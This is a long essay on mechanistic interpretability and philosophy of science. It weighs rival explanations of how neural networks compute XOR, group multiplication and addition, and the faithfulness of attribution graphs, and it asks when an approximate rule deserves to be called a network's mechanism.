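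They then removed the two coordinates from Llama's activations, and its accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. In the algorithm, every carry has to pass through this one variable. About 45% of two-digit sums have a carry from the ones column, so if the network worked like the algorithm and treated every sum as having no carry once the variable was gone, its accuracy would fall to about 55%. Networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part, as the backup name movers do, so the result doesn't prove that the network never uses those coordinates. But it is strong evidence against the match, and a test that only swapped values would not have produced that evidence.

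## What if two explanations are equally simple and faithful?

Removing two coordinates was enough to show that the match in Llama's addition was false. In other cases, several explanations of one network pass every test that researchers apply. Lewis relied on one system being clearly better than the rest. For a very small network, researchers can check whether one explanation is clearly best by listing the candidates.

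### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests ever leave only one explanation. They distinguished two strategies. In "where, then what", researchers find a circuit that gives the same outputs as the network, then work out what each part computes. In "what, then where", they start with a candidate algorithm, then swap neurons' values to find ones that behave like the algorithm's variables.

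Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is small enough that they could test every circuit, and 85 circuits gave the right answer every time on their own. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate and found 45,543 consistent readings, an average of about 536 per circuit.

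When the researchers started from algorithms, they tried only two. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. The other checks separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is. The algorithms differ because only the second one distinguishes which input is 1. Both matched the network perfectly, and there were 159 ways to place them among its neurons.

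Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training one network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

The totals overstate how much the explanations disagree. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit from another XOR network. In one reading, the output neuron computes "not P", and in another, "Q and not P", where P and Q are the two neurons before it. These differ only when P and Q are both 0, which doesn't happen on any of the four possible inputs. If we merge readings that give every neuron the same value on every input, only six remain.

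The six explanations differ only in which neuron values they count as 0 and which as 1. Each first-layer neuron has a high value when neither input is 1, a middle value when one is, and a low value when both are. If the middle value counts as 0, the neuron is a NOR gate, and if it counts as 1, the neuron is a NAND gate. A description with all three levels would replace both the NOR and NAND descriptions.

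The test for circuits was also lenient, since a circuit only had to work on its own. A network with redundant components will contain many such circuits, and Wang and colleagues designed their completeness test to catch this. But neither point resolves the conflict between the two XOR algorithms.

Choosing the smallest circuit would shorten the list. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this solves the problem, and ask why an entirely different explanation should be rejected for having one more node. One node adds only a few bits to the description length, and a different code could easily reverse such a small difference.

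### Two accounts of group multiplication

Two teams of researchers have also come to incompatible conclusions about how a real network performs its task. Both trained the same kind of network, with one hidden layer, to combine permutations of five items. A permutation is a way of rearranging the items, and there are 120. The network is given two permutations and has to name the single permutation that has the same effect as carrying out the first and then the second.

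Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that the network multiplies matrices. One can assign each permutation a matrix, a square table of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. Such an assignment is called a representation. On their account, the network looks up matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) for its two inputs, multiplies them, and gives each possible answer c the score

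tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹))

where c⁻¹ undoes c and tr, the trace, is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when c exactly matches a combined with b. Two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's output scores.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where the matrix is a single number recording whether a permutation is even or odd. According to the paper, the neurons sort permutations into cosets, here the sets of permutations that move a given item to a given place.

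Suppose a neuron has to detect whether the combined permutation moves item 5 to place 1. The first permutation moves item 5 to some place p, and the second moves whatever is in some place q to place 1. Item 5 therefore ends up in place 1 exactly when p = q. The neuron gives q the value 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 as q goes from 1 to 5, gives p the opposite value, and adds the two. If p and q are both 2, the sum is −2 + 2 = 0. If p is 4 and q is 2, it is 2 + 2 = 4. The sum is zero only when item 5 ends up in place 1. The same test can be done for each of the 25 pairs of item and place, and the results together identify the combined permutation.

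The two accounts are hard to tell apart from the outputs. In the simplest representation, each matrix consists of 0s and 1s that record where each item goes, and its trace is the number of items that don't move. The trace in the formula above therefore counts the items that c sends to the same place as the correct answer does. Counting shared cosets gives the same number. Chughtai and colleagues' network used a four-dimensional version, whose trace is always one lower. Stander and colleagues prove a more general connection of this kind, so high correlations with the trace support both accounts.

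Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but missed how the neurons work together. Every matrix in the four-dimensional representation rearranges the same five evenly spaced points. Measured along a chosen direction, these points can lie at 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, the values in the coset example. The matrices explain where the values come from, and the cosets explain what the neuron does with them. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's input weights have this structure exactly when they fit both teams' descriptions.

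They also tried to turn the explanations into proofs of accuracy, like those for the transformers that find the largest of four numbers. If all 25 kinds of neuron use the same direction, the network treats every pair of permutations alike, so they need to check an idealised version of it on only one pair instead of 14,400. The rest of the proof bounds how far the real network can differ from the idealised one.

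The proofs based on cosets guaranteed 0% accuracy for all 100 networks. The matrix account did not explain the matrix multiplication step, so it could not support a useful proof either. Wu and colleagues' own explanation guaranteed 50.4% accuracy on average, in about a third of the time needed to check every pair. The guaranteed accuracy was near 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for the others. Many of the failures had an identifiable cause, such as neurons that used different directions. For the 55 networks with no known departure from the explanation, the average was 91.7%.

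A bound of 0% does not refute the coset account, because a better proof based on it might give a higher bound. But the proofs distinguished between explanations that interventions had failed to tell apart. Stander and colleagues had supported their coset account by altering the network in several ways and checking the effects. Wu and colleagues made the same alterations to a network that the account cannot fit, and the results still appeared to support it.

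Chughtai and colleagues were puzzled that networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size. The new explanation also accounts for this, because the first representation needs five points and so at least 25 neurons, while the second needs ten points and 100 neurons.

### Heuristics or trigonometry?

There are two accounts of how large language models add. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that models use a "bag of heuristics". In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer in the middle and late layers are enough for most arithmetic. Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern and raise the scores of matching answers. For example, one is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180. Each neuron contributes a little, and the right answer gets the highest total score.

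Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to patterns of this kind. When they switched off all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on the sums it applied to fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, a larger drop than on other sums. They conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor pure memorisation.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) describes a single algorithm, the Clock. The model represents a number by its size and by its position on four dials, which complete a turn every 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. To add 27 and 64, it starts each dial at its position for 27 and turns it further by the amount for 64. On the dial of 10, 7 steps plus 4 make one full turn and 1 step, so the answer ends in 1. On the dial of 100, the pointer stops at 91.

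They tested this by replacing the model's activations for a number with values calculated from the dials and the number's size. In GPT-J, restoring the real activations raised the right answer's score by 8.34, and using the calculated ones raised it by 7.21. A standard statistical summary with the same number of dimensions raised it by 6.13.

Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so different models cannot explain the disagreement. They may partly be describing the same thing in different ways. A neuron that follows the dial of 10 might be most active when the answer ends in 1. Nikankin and colleagues could call this a heuristic for answers ending in 1, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would say the neuron reads the dial. If its activity follows a cosine, it is still at 81% of its peak for answers ending in 0 or 2, so the heuristic is a lossy summary of the curve. A neuron that follows the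 dial of 100 is most active for a range of answers, and many of the heuristics also describe such ranges.

The accounts could still conflict over how the model gets from the dials for 27 and 64 to the dials for 91. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that it uses identities such as

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

but they could not isolate this calculation. If the model does use the identity, it has a general algorithm for the central step. If many neurons each recognise some combination of digits and together move the pointer to the right place, the Clock describes the result of that step and the heuristics describe how it happens. Neither study settles this.

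The accounts also cover different facts. Nikankin and colleagues studied all four operations with numbers up to 1,000, while the Clock describes adding numbers below 100. For multiplying by 1.5, the dials did worse than the statistical summary, at 5.16 compared with 6.65. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the Clock may be one of several methods the models use, even for addition.

### When different circuits do the same job

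Research published in 2026 suggests that some apparent ties are not between rival mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied a task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again and has to continue with D. They varied only how common the words were. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, running three separate searches for each model in each range of word frequency.

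A core of connections shared by most frequency ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. The circuits had looked specialised because those for rare words were larger and those for different frequencies contained different connections. When the team swapped activations between prompts with common and rare words, the model could use either. They conclude that each search picks one of many interchangeable subgraphs.

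A test that finds no difference might be insensitive, so the researchers also trained small transformers to follow two different rules. Each transformer was trained to copy from the prompt when given one cue, and to ignore the prompt and use a memorised answer when given another. The method detected the difference in all six transformers where the researchers had confirmed that the rules relied on different components.

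The result appeared only in the stricter test, which keeps just the connections the search selected. The researchers did not look for specialisation at particular word positions or in features inside a component, so a difference could remain at that finer level of detail.

### Why discovery runs disagree

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* traces the variation between circuits to several causes, including the search method. EAP-IG estimates a connection's importance by changing the input in small steps and multiplying the total change in the connection's signal by the average slope of the output. Suppose the signal rises by 8 in the first step and 2 in the second, while the output rises by 8 and then stays flat. The signal's real contribution is 8, but EAP-IG gives 10 × 0.5 = 5. The paper's alternative, CEAP, multiplies each step's slope by the signal's change in that step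 and adds the results, which gives 8.

To compare the methods, the researchers drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from the same source and used each method to find a circuit for each set. They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections they shared by the number that appeared in either. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, and were similarly faithful. Some of the disagreement between EAP-IG's runs was therefore due to error in the method.

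When prompts are reworded, by contrast, the researchers conclude that the model really uses different circuits for different sentence templates. Low overlap between circuits would not show this by itself, but Rai and colleagues found that circuits transferred poorly between versions of the indirect-object task, which suggests that some of the differences are real.

A third kind of variation is in the faithfulness scores. A circuit can have a good average score but a terrible score on one prompt, because the score is a ratio. Suppose that changing a corrupted prompt back to the original changes the network's output by 0.80 and the circuit's by 0.74. The ratio is 0.925, close to the ideal of 1. On another prompt the changes are 0.02 and 0.08. The circuit is again off by 0.06, but the ratio is 4. The paper considers most of this variation harmless.

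### Testing two interpretations for equivalence

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks use the same algorithm without first working out what it is. They make several versions of each network by altering parts that don't matter for the task. They then check whether a version of network A has activations more like those of another version of A or those of a version of B. If the networks share an algorithm, either result should be equally likely. If f is the share of comparisons in which a network is closer to its own kind, the score is

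1 − |2f − 1|

which is 1 when f is a half and 0 when f is 1.

They tried this on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with each other but only 0.01 with the counting ones, so the score also reflects how closely two algorithms are related. On the task of identifying indirect objects, GPT-2 and Pythia models averaged 0.13 with each other, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

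The test compares two networks, so it can't be used directly to decide between two explanations of the same network. A researcher could build a network that follows each explanation and see which one the trained network resembles. This might have helped with group multiplication, where the accounts differ about what the hidden neurons compute, but it would not help with readings of an XOR circuit that differ only in the names they give to the same activations. For language models, the test also depends on someone having found the right circuit, because the altered versions are supposed to leave that circuit intact.

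### What happens to the laws in a tie?

If two systems balance simplicity and strength equally well, a defender of the best-system account could say that there are no laws, that only what the systems share is law, or that each system's laws hold relative to its own vocabulary.

Taken literally, Lewis's condition implies that there are no laws in a tie, since no system is best. Nothing about how the XOR network works would then count as a law, even though all the readings of the listed circuit agree on a good deal. For group multiplication, drawing that conclusion would have been premature. The two accounts seemed tied only while researchers looked at output scores and a few interventions. Looking at how the neurons combine led to a better account than either. The accounts of addition may not be tied, because they cover different ranges of sums.

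Keeping only what the systems share works well for the copying circuits, where the shared part performs nearly all of the computation. For addition, it leaves a modest but useful account in which a few attention heads bring the two numbers to the last position, where neurons in the later MLPs produce the answer. For the two XOR algorithms, it leaves little beyond the fact that the network computes XOR, which we already knew. Adding another equally simple and faithful system can also shrink the shared part.

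With group multiplication, this policy would have discarded the most useful findings. The matrix account does not predict that neurons sort permutations into cosets, and the coset account does not fully explain why each neuron uses a single representation, so neither fact belongs to both accounts. Wu and colleagues made progress by accepting both facts and looking for a structure that implies them.

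Callender and Cohen treat laws in the sciences as relative to a vocabulary, an approach that best fits the addition example. "Active when the answer ends in 1" is a short rule about a neuron, and "turn the dial by four steps" is a short rule about directions in the activations. Both can be good summaries of the same model. The XOR algorithms are both written in terms of logic gates, so the choice of vocabulary does not distinguish them.

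A choice of vocabulary also cannot settle a disagreement about what the network does. Chughtai and colleagues hold that the hidden neurons multiply matrices, and Stander and colleagues deny it. Similarly, the middle layers either multiply cosines and sines or they don't, and calling the Clock a law in one vocabulary and the heuristics laws in another would not make us any more certain which is true.

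## When does an approximate rule deserve to be called the mechanism?

Researchers disagree about whether a network multiplies matrices or sorts permutations into cosets, but they agree that a good account should explain how the network gets its answers, not only summarize what the answers are. Best-system laws may not meet this standard, because Lewis treats a law as a summary of events, and philosophers have long doubted that a summary can explain the events it summarizes.

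### Can a summary explain its own instances?

Philosophers call laws that only summarise facts "Humean", after David Hume. Lange (2023), in *A new circularity in explanations by Humean laws of nature*, traces the doubt about whether such laws can explain to Fred Dretske, who remarked in 1977 that calling a universal truth explanatory is like calling a breath of air a chair. In 2007 Tim Maudlin objected that if laws are only patterns in local facts, those facts make the laws what they are, so the laws cannot then be used to explain the facts.

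Lange's example is a flame that burns yellow because it contains sodium salt. Chemists explain its colour by the law that all such flames burn yellow. But on Lewis's account, that generalisation is a law partly because of the yellow flames it covers, including this one, since each adds to the generalisation's strength. The flame's colour therefore seems to help explain itself.

In *Humean Laws and Explanation*, Loewer (2019) replies that the circle combines two kinds of explanation. A metaphysical explanation identifies what a fact consists in, as a gas's temperature consists in the energy of its molecules. A scientific explanation uses a law to connect an event to its causes, or derives a narrow law from a wider one. The flame metaphysically explains the law, and the law scientifically explains the flame, so nothing explains itself in either sense.

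Lange argued in 2013 that the two kinds of explanation combine. If rising temperature explains why a balloon burst, and the rise consists in molecules moving faster, then the faster molecules also explain the burst. By the same reasoning, the flame would scientifically explain itself. Loewer replies that this reasoning holds for causes, and that only someone who already thinks laws govern events would treat a law like a cause.

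Dorst, in *Humean Laws, Explanatory Circularity, and the Aim of Scientific Explanation*, rejects the link for another reason. He thinks science seeks explanations because they lead to useful predictions. For example, Newton's theory of gravity gives a definite prediction for a meteor that arrives from space and falls to the ground, whereas someone with only Kepler's laws for planets and Galileo's law for falling bodies would not know which to apply. In his view, metaphysics does not share this aim, so a metaphysical explanation of a law need not become part of the scientific explanations that use the law. Dorst adds that self-explanation would be useless for prediction, because any theory could explain any fact that way. He treats the balloon example as two scientific explanations in a row.

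Dorst was answering Lange's earlier arguments. The argument Lange published in 2023 avoids the link altogether:

1. The flame's yellow colour helps to explain why the generalisation is a law and not an accidental truth.
2. Being a law explains why the generalisation can explain the flame's colour.
3. So the flame's colour helps to explain why the law can explain that same colour.

Both premises are metaphysical explanations, so separating metaphysics from science no longer helps. The contrast between a law and an accidental truth is essential. Everyone accepts that a yellow flame helps make the generalisation true, but it also helps make the generalisation a law only on an account like Lewis's.

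A defender can accept the conclusion but deny that it is a problem. On this view, a scientific explanation only fits an event into a simple, wide-ranging pattern, and the event doesn't depend on the pattern. Lange replies that this hardly counts as explaining. He discusses a student who explains sitting at the back of a lecture by saying that all the cool kids do. This may only hint that the student has the same reason as the others, without giving the reason. Dorst's view suggests that a pattern is explanatory if it helps people predict, but this answer concedes Lange's main point that the pattern isn't responsible for the event.

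### From flames to attention heads

The explanation "GPT-2 small wrote 'Mary' because it names the other person" has the same weakness as the remark about the cool kids. The answer "Mary" is one of the facts that make the rule true. The rule suggests that whatever produced "Mary" here also produces the right name on similar prompts, which is useful to know, but it doesn't identify the mechanism.

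This objection applies less to a circuit that researchers have tested by intervention. When they claim that a name-mover head raised the score for "Mary", they cite the head's output, which is distinct from the answer and computed before it. Replacing the head's output changes the score, but overwriting the final score leaves the head's output unchanged. Lange thinks an explanation should identify this kind of dependence.

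The objection is still partly right. "This head copies names" summarises what the head does on many prompts, so it can't explain why the head copied "Mary" on a particular prompt. The weights and activations explain that, and the general claim helps a researcher choose which of them to examine. If someone chose a circuit only because it reproduced the outputs, without testing its parts, it would be closer to another summary of the outputs.

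Loewer also discusses the philosopher John Foster's complaint that the regular behaviour of falling bodies would be an astonishing coincidence if nothing lay behind it. A defender of Lewis has to accept that the most basic regularities have no scientific explanation. But every regularity in a network's outputs follows from the weights and the forward pass, so a researcher who has only a rule about outputs can always look for how the network's computation produces it.

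### Parts and causal steps

Many philosophers of biology hold that explaining something means describing its mechanism, the parts and activities organised to produce it. Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, distinguishes models that fit the data from models that explain. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that closely reproduce the electrical pulse in a squid's nerve fibre. They chose their equations for the membrane's changing conductance to fit the measurements, before anyone knew about the protein channels that open and close in the membrane. Craver argues that these equations described the changes in conductance without explaining them.

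Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, make a similar case for neural networks. One of their examples is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A method that highlights the most important part of an image would have picked out the label, but would not have explained why CLIP relied on it and ignored the fruit. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This finding explains the mistake and suggests that other labels would cause similar ones.

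Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn this outlook into four conditions for a mechanistic explanation of a network. The explanation must be model-level, meaning it explains the network itself and not the software around it, which may choose among possible tokens or run web searches. It must be ontic, referring to things that exist in the network. It must be causal-mechanistic, following a continuous chain of causes from input to output. And it must be falsifiable, so that some possible result would count against it.

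On one account, causal-mechanistic explanations differ from those that cite correlations, purposes or general laws. By this standard, a law about a network's outputs is never a mechanistic explanation, even if it has no exceptions.

It's less clear whether the conditions exclude approximations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast ontic explanations with those that make a system easier to understand by using idealisations that may not correspond to reality. Read strictly, this contrast would rule out "the head copies the name", since no head puts all its attention on one token. But they define an explanation as explanatorily faithful to a network, on a set of inputs, to the extent that the activations it gives for each layer closely match the network's own. If the name gets 0.91 of the attention instead of 1, the explanation is somewhat less faithful, but the head still exists and still attends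 mostly to the name. The ontic condition counts more heavily against an explanation whose parts have no counterpart in the network, like the neurons in ARC's handmade networks that ARC could not match to neurons in the trained networks.

### Real patterns

Daniel Dennett's 1991 essay *Real Patterns* asked how beliefs and desires can be real if they don't correspond to particular states of the brain. *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* (Gładziejewski, 2025) explains Dennett's answer, which uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off in steps. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off switches on if exactly three are.

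In Conway's Game of Life, some groups of cells behave like moving objects. A glider is a group of five cells that returns to its original shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. To find where a glider on a 100-by-100 grid will be after 200 steps, one could apply the rule two million times, or move the glider 50 cells along the diagonal. The short method works unless the glider runs into something or reaches the edge. Gliders aren't part of the rule, but Dennett counts them as real because a description in terms of gliders is shorter than a cell-by-cell one, and this is a mathematical fact that doesn't depend on the observer. He takes the same view of beliefs, which let people predict each other's behaviour without tracking what happens in the brain.

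Being a real pattern is a fairly low standard. Gładziejewski compares descriptions of the string 0110111001101110. "Repeat 01 eight times" counts as 2 bits and gets 10 of the 16 digits wrong. "Repeat 01101111 twice" counts as 8 bits and gets 2 wrong. At one bit per error, the totals are 12 and 10, compared with 16 for writing out the string, so both descriptions compress it. One bit per error is generous, because it doesn't cover recording which digits are wrong. Yet the first description is wrong more often than it is right, and "repeat 01101110 twice" also counts as 8 bits and makes no errors. So compressing the data isn't enough to show that a description captures the process that produced them.

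Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, apply Dennett's idea to language models. They argue that the structures linguists describe are real patterns in language, even if no circuit in a brain or a network corresponds to them exactly. They compare these structures to beliefs. People believe the moon isn't made of cheese even if they have never thought about it, so probably nothing in their heads consistently corresponds to that belief. But the concept of belief still helps predict what people do.

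Futrell and Mahowald's article responds to comments from other researchers, including the philosophers Ryan Nefdt and James Ladyman, who ask whether the patterns are in the language or in the head. They also suggest that Futrell and Mahowald have Dennett's idea somewhat backwards, because complex patterns in the Game of Life arise from simple rules, whereas a grammar is a neat theory of something messy. Futrell and Mahowald reply that the processes underlying beliefs are also messy. This seems fair, since Dennett requires the higher-level description to be shorter, not the underlying process to be simple.

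Another philosopher, Raphaël Millière, thinks Futrell and Mahowald undersell mechanistic interpretability, which can test which algorithms networks learn for linguistic tasks. The two welcome this work but doubt that it will give clean answers. They argue that if linguistic competence required a circuit that computes some function exactly, researchers would not find that competence in a brain either.

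Dennett's view and the mechanists' view are compatible when the pattern is in the outputs, because a grammar can be a real pattern in a model's sentences without being the mechanism that produces them. A pattern that fits the activations only approximately is a harder case. It could pass Dennett's test for being real because it compresses the data, but a mechanist would still ask whether the network's answers depend on it.

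### What can an explanation leave out?

Two philosophers of science have defended approximations in causal explanations. In *Depth* (2008), Michael Strevens proposes removing every detail that makes no difference to the outcome. If a ten-kilogram cannonball breaks a window, its exact weight is irrelevant, because a slightly lighter ball would have broken the window too. For Strevens, an idealisation deliberately gets such a detail wrong, often by setting it to zero, to show that it doesn't matter. Angela Potochnik goes further in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017). She argues that scientists usually want to understand one causal pattern among many, and can idealise away causes outside that pattern, even if they affect the outcome.

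By Strevens's standard, whether an explanation can leave out the 118 attention heads in GPT-2 small that are outside Wang and colleagues' circuit depends on what needs explaining. On a typical sentence, leaving them out doesn't change which name the model prefers, so an explanation of that preference can ignore them. But they matter for explaining the exact probabilities and the model's mistakes, most of which the circuit fails to reproduce.

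Potochnik's view could still justify the omission if the researcher only wants to understand how the network usually gets the name right. But then the circuit is at most the mechanism for the right answers, and the researcher should describe it that way.

### A readable substitute

Anthropic's circuit-tracing method is a good test of both views because researchers using it study a substitute for the network. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) replaces a language model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network built from features that are easier to interpret than neurons. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. The transcoder learns to reproduce the original MLP outputs with as few active features as possible.

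They tried this on an 18-layer test model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The largest transcoder for the test model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active for each token, and its reconstruction error was about 11.5%. When the transcoder replaced the MLPs, the model's most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts. These were fairly hard prompts, which the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

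To get closer to the original model, the researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They fix the attention patterns and the factors that rescale the activations at their original values, then add error terms to correct whatever the transcoder got wrong. If an MLP's output is 7 in some direction and the features supply 6, the error term is 1. With these changes, every activation and output matches the original exactly.

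This exact match is no evidence that the features are right, because the error terms guarantee it. If the transcoder had no features, the error terms would equal the MLP outputs, and the match would still be perfect.

The researchers then draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are the tokens in the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. The strength of the link from feature s to feature t is

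A = a × w

where a is the activity of s and w is the weight of the connection between them on that prompt. The links into a feature add up to its total input. Error terms have outgoing links but no incoming ones, so the graph contains no explanation of where they come from. In one example, features supplied about 80% of the input to the important nodes. But only 61% of the influence on the output led all the way back to the prompt, and the rest began at error terms.

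Even for a short prompt, a graph can have millions of links, so the researchers remove the less important parts. For a prompt about an acronym, they report how completeness, the share of the important nodes' input that the remaining features explain, falls with the number of nodes:

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The default setting keeps 55 nodes, which is the best choice only if one values removing a node as much as about 0.16 to 0.43 percentage points of completeness. Each of the other graphs is best under some other weighting, so this is an unkind case in Lewis's sense.

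The mechanists require an unbroken chain of causes, and the error terms leave gaps in it. The features may still be a real pattern by Dennett's standard, since a few dozen of them can summarise much of what happens on a prompt. But this summary is less compact than it looks, because the reader also needs the dictionary of 10 million features. Recovering the original activations exactly also requires the error terms, each of which contains as many numbers as the MLP output it corrects.

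### Whose mechanism does the graph show?

An attribution graph shows the mechanism of the local replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues warn that the original model may work differently even though all the activations match. They use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for how similarly the two models respond to changes in their activations. This is stricter than Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of explanatory faithfulness, which requires only that the activations match. Applied literally to a single prompt, that definition would count the local replacement model as perfectly faithful. A definition that also required matching responses to interventions would avoid this.

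*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows how a substitute can produce the right outputs by a different method from the original network's. The original network replaces each input number with its absolute value, using one neuron when the number is positive and another when it is negative. Olah trained a transcoder to imitate it on data in which one input, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appeared about 5% of the time. The transcoder learned a feature that recognised this input and produced the whole answer at once, although the original network treats the input like any other. It did so because its training penalised active features, and one memorised answer needs fewer of them than three separate absolute values.

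Suppose the feature adds up the first three numbers, subtracts 2 and writes the result in all three places. For (1, 1, 1), its output matches the original's. If the first number changes to 0.9, the original gives (0.9, 1, 1), but the feature gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). We can therefore detect a difference by slightly changing the input, even though the outputs match on the repeated input. Olah found that the memorised feature disappeared when training also penalised differences in how the transcoder and the original respond to small changes. He describes these results as very preliminary.

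*Circuit Tracing* describes a possible example in a real language model, on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contained a chain of seven steps between features that all represent Copenhagen. Other Copenhagen features activated one for Denmark, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforced each other. The cross-layer transcoder merged the repeated features into the first layer. The resulting graph is easier to read, but it misrepresents the mechanism if the original model builds up the signal step by step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this problem in a toy model whose mechanism is known. A cross-layer transcoder can rewrite that model's multi-step circuit as a sum of one-step circuits and still match its behaviour.

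Tests on the original models gave mixed results. For the sum 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for "ends in 6", the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. But when they reversed the features for "ends in 9", it answered 91, although by the same reasoning it should have answered 92. The graph correctly showed which part of the answer would change, but not always the new value.

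In a broader test, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of actually removing the first feature. The researchers also made the same changes to activations in the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and the differences grew from layer to layer after that. Larger transcoders matched the original's outputs more often but seemed slightly less faithful by this test, so a better match in outputs doesn't guarantee a better account of the mechanism.

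Researchers can still learn something about the original model from a graph, but they have to check each claim on the model itself. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs with suitable caution, saying that they "(partially) reveal" the steps a model took.

### Three marks of a mechanism

Mechanists and defenders of real patterns could agree to call an approximate rule the mechanism if it met three criteria. These criteria are an inference from their arguments, not a published standard.

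The first sign that an approximate rule is the mechanism is that interventions have the effects it predicts. The prediction should specify what will change and in which direction, since many explanations imply that removing a part will have some effect. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish knowing that a part matters from knowing what it does. In one of their examples, temporarily silencing a brain region in zebra finches disrupts their song immediately, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover their song. The sudden silencing disturbs other regions, so its effect doesn't show what the silenced region itself contributes.

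Relying on one kind of intervention can mislead researchers about which parts of a network matter. When researchers remove GPT-2 small's name movers, backup heads take over, which makes the name movers look less important than they are. The false carry variable in Llama's addition looked more important than it was, because swapping its values changed the answers as predicted, even though removing it hardly affected accuracy.

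Another mark is that the residual, whatever its size, has no structure. Most of the errors that "it names the other person" made involved the keys, so the rule was clearly missing something. The same number of errors scattered among unrelated prompts would have been weaker evidence of that. For Dennett, structure in the residual is another real pattern that the rule leaves out, and for a mechanist it may be a sign of another working part.

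Researchers can find structure in a residual, but they can't prove that it has none, because no program can find the shortest description of every data set. They can only report what they looked for. They also need to report the residual's size, because a residual with no known structure can still affect the output, as Gross and colleagues found when small errors accumulated in their proofs. By this standard, an attribution graph with large error terms is incomplete until someone has examined those terms.

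The rule should also hold on new inputs. Olah's memorised feature works perfectly on one input but fails on nearby ones. Rai and colleagues' circuit for questions about the first object on a list did badly on questions about the eighth. A local replacement model can't pass this test as it stands, because its attention patterns and error terms come from a single prompt. Researchers would have to extract a general claim from the graph, such as "these features detect numbers ending in 6", and test it on other sums.

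A rule can hold on new inputs even if the parts that carry it out change. Hu and colleagues cite research in which circuits kept roughly the same algorithm throughout training and across model sizes, while the attention heads that implemented it changed. The algorithm might then be the mechanism in all of these models, but a list of heads would describe only one of them.

### Which claims survive?

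A rule that lacks one of these marks may still support a weaker claim:

| What the tests found | Strongest claim |
|---|---|
| The rule holds on new inputs, but nobody has tested its parts or the interventions failed | It predicts the output |
| Interventions succeed, but the residual has structure | The parts contribute to the output |
| Interventions succeed and the residual has no known structure, but nobody has tried new inputs | It is the mechanism on the tested prompts |
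| The rule has all three marks | It is the mechanism, within a stated range of inputs and margin of error |

The rule "It names the other person" belongs in the first row. It predicts GPT-2 small's answers well on ordinary sentences without the keys, but it doesn't mention any parts that someone could intervene on.

Wang and colleagues' 26 heads belong in the second. Interventions show that many of them affect the choice of name. But Zhang and colleagues examined the network's errors and found that heads outside the circuit carried information about the object, so the residual has structure. The 26 heads contribute to the behaviour, but calling them "the mechanism" overstates their role. The attribution graph for 36 + 59 supports a similar claim about the features for last digits, although the answer of 91 leaves their exact role uncertain.

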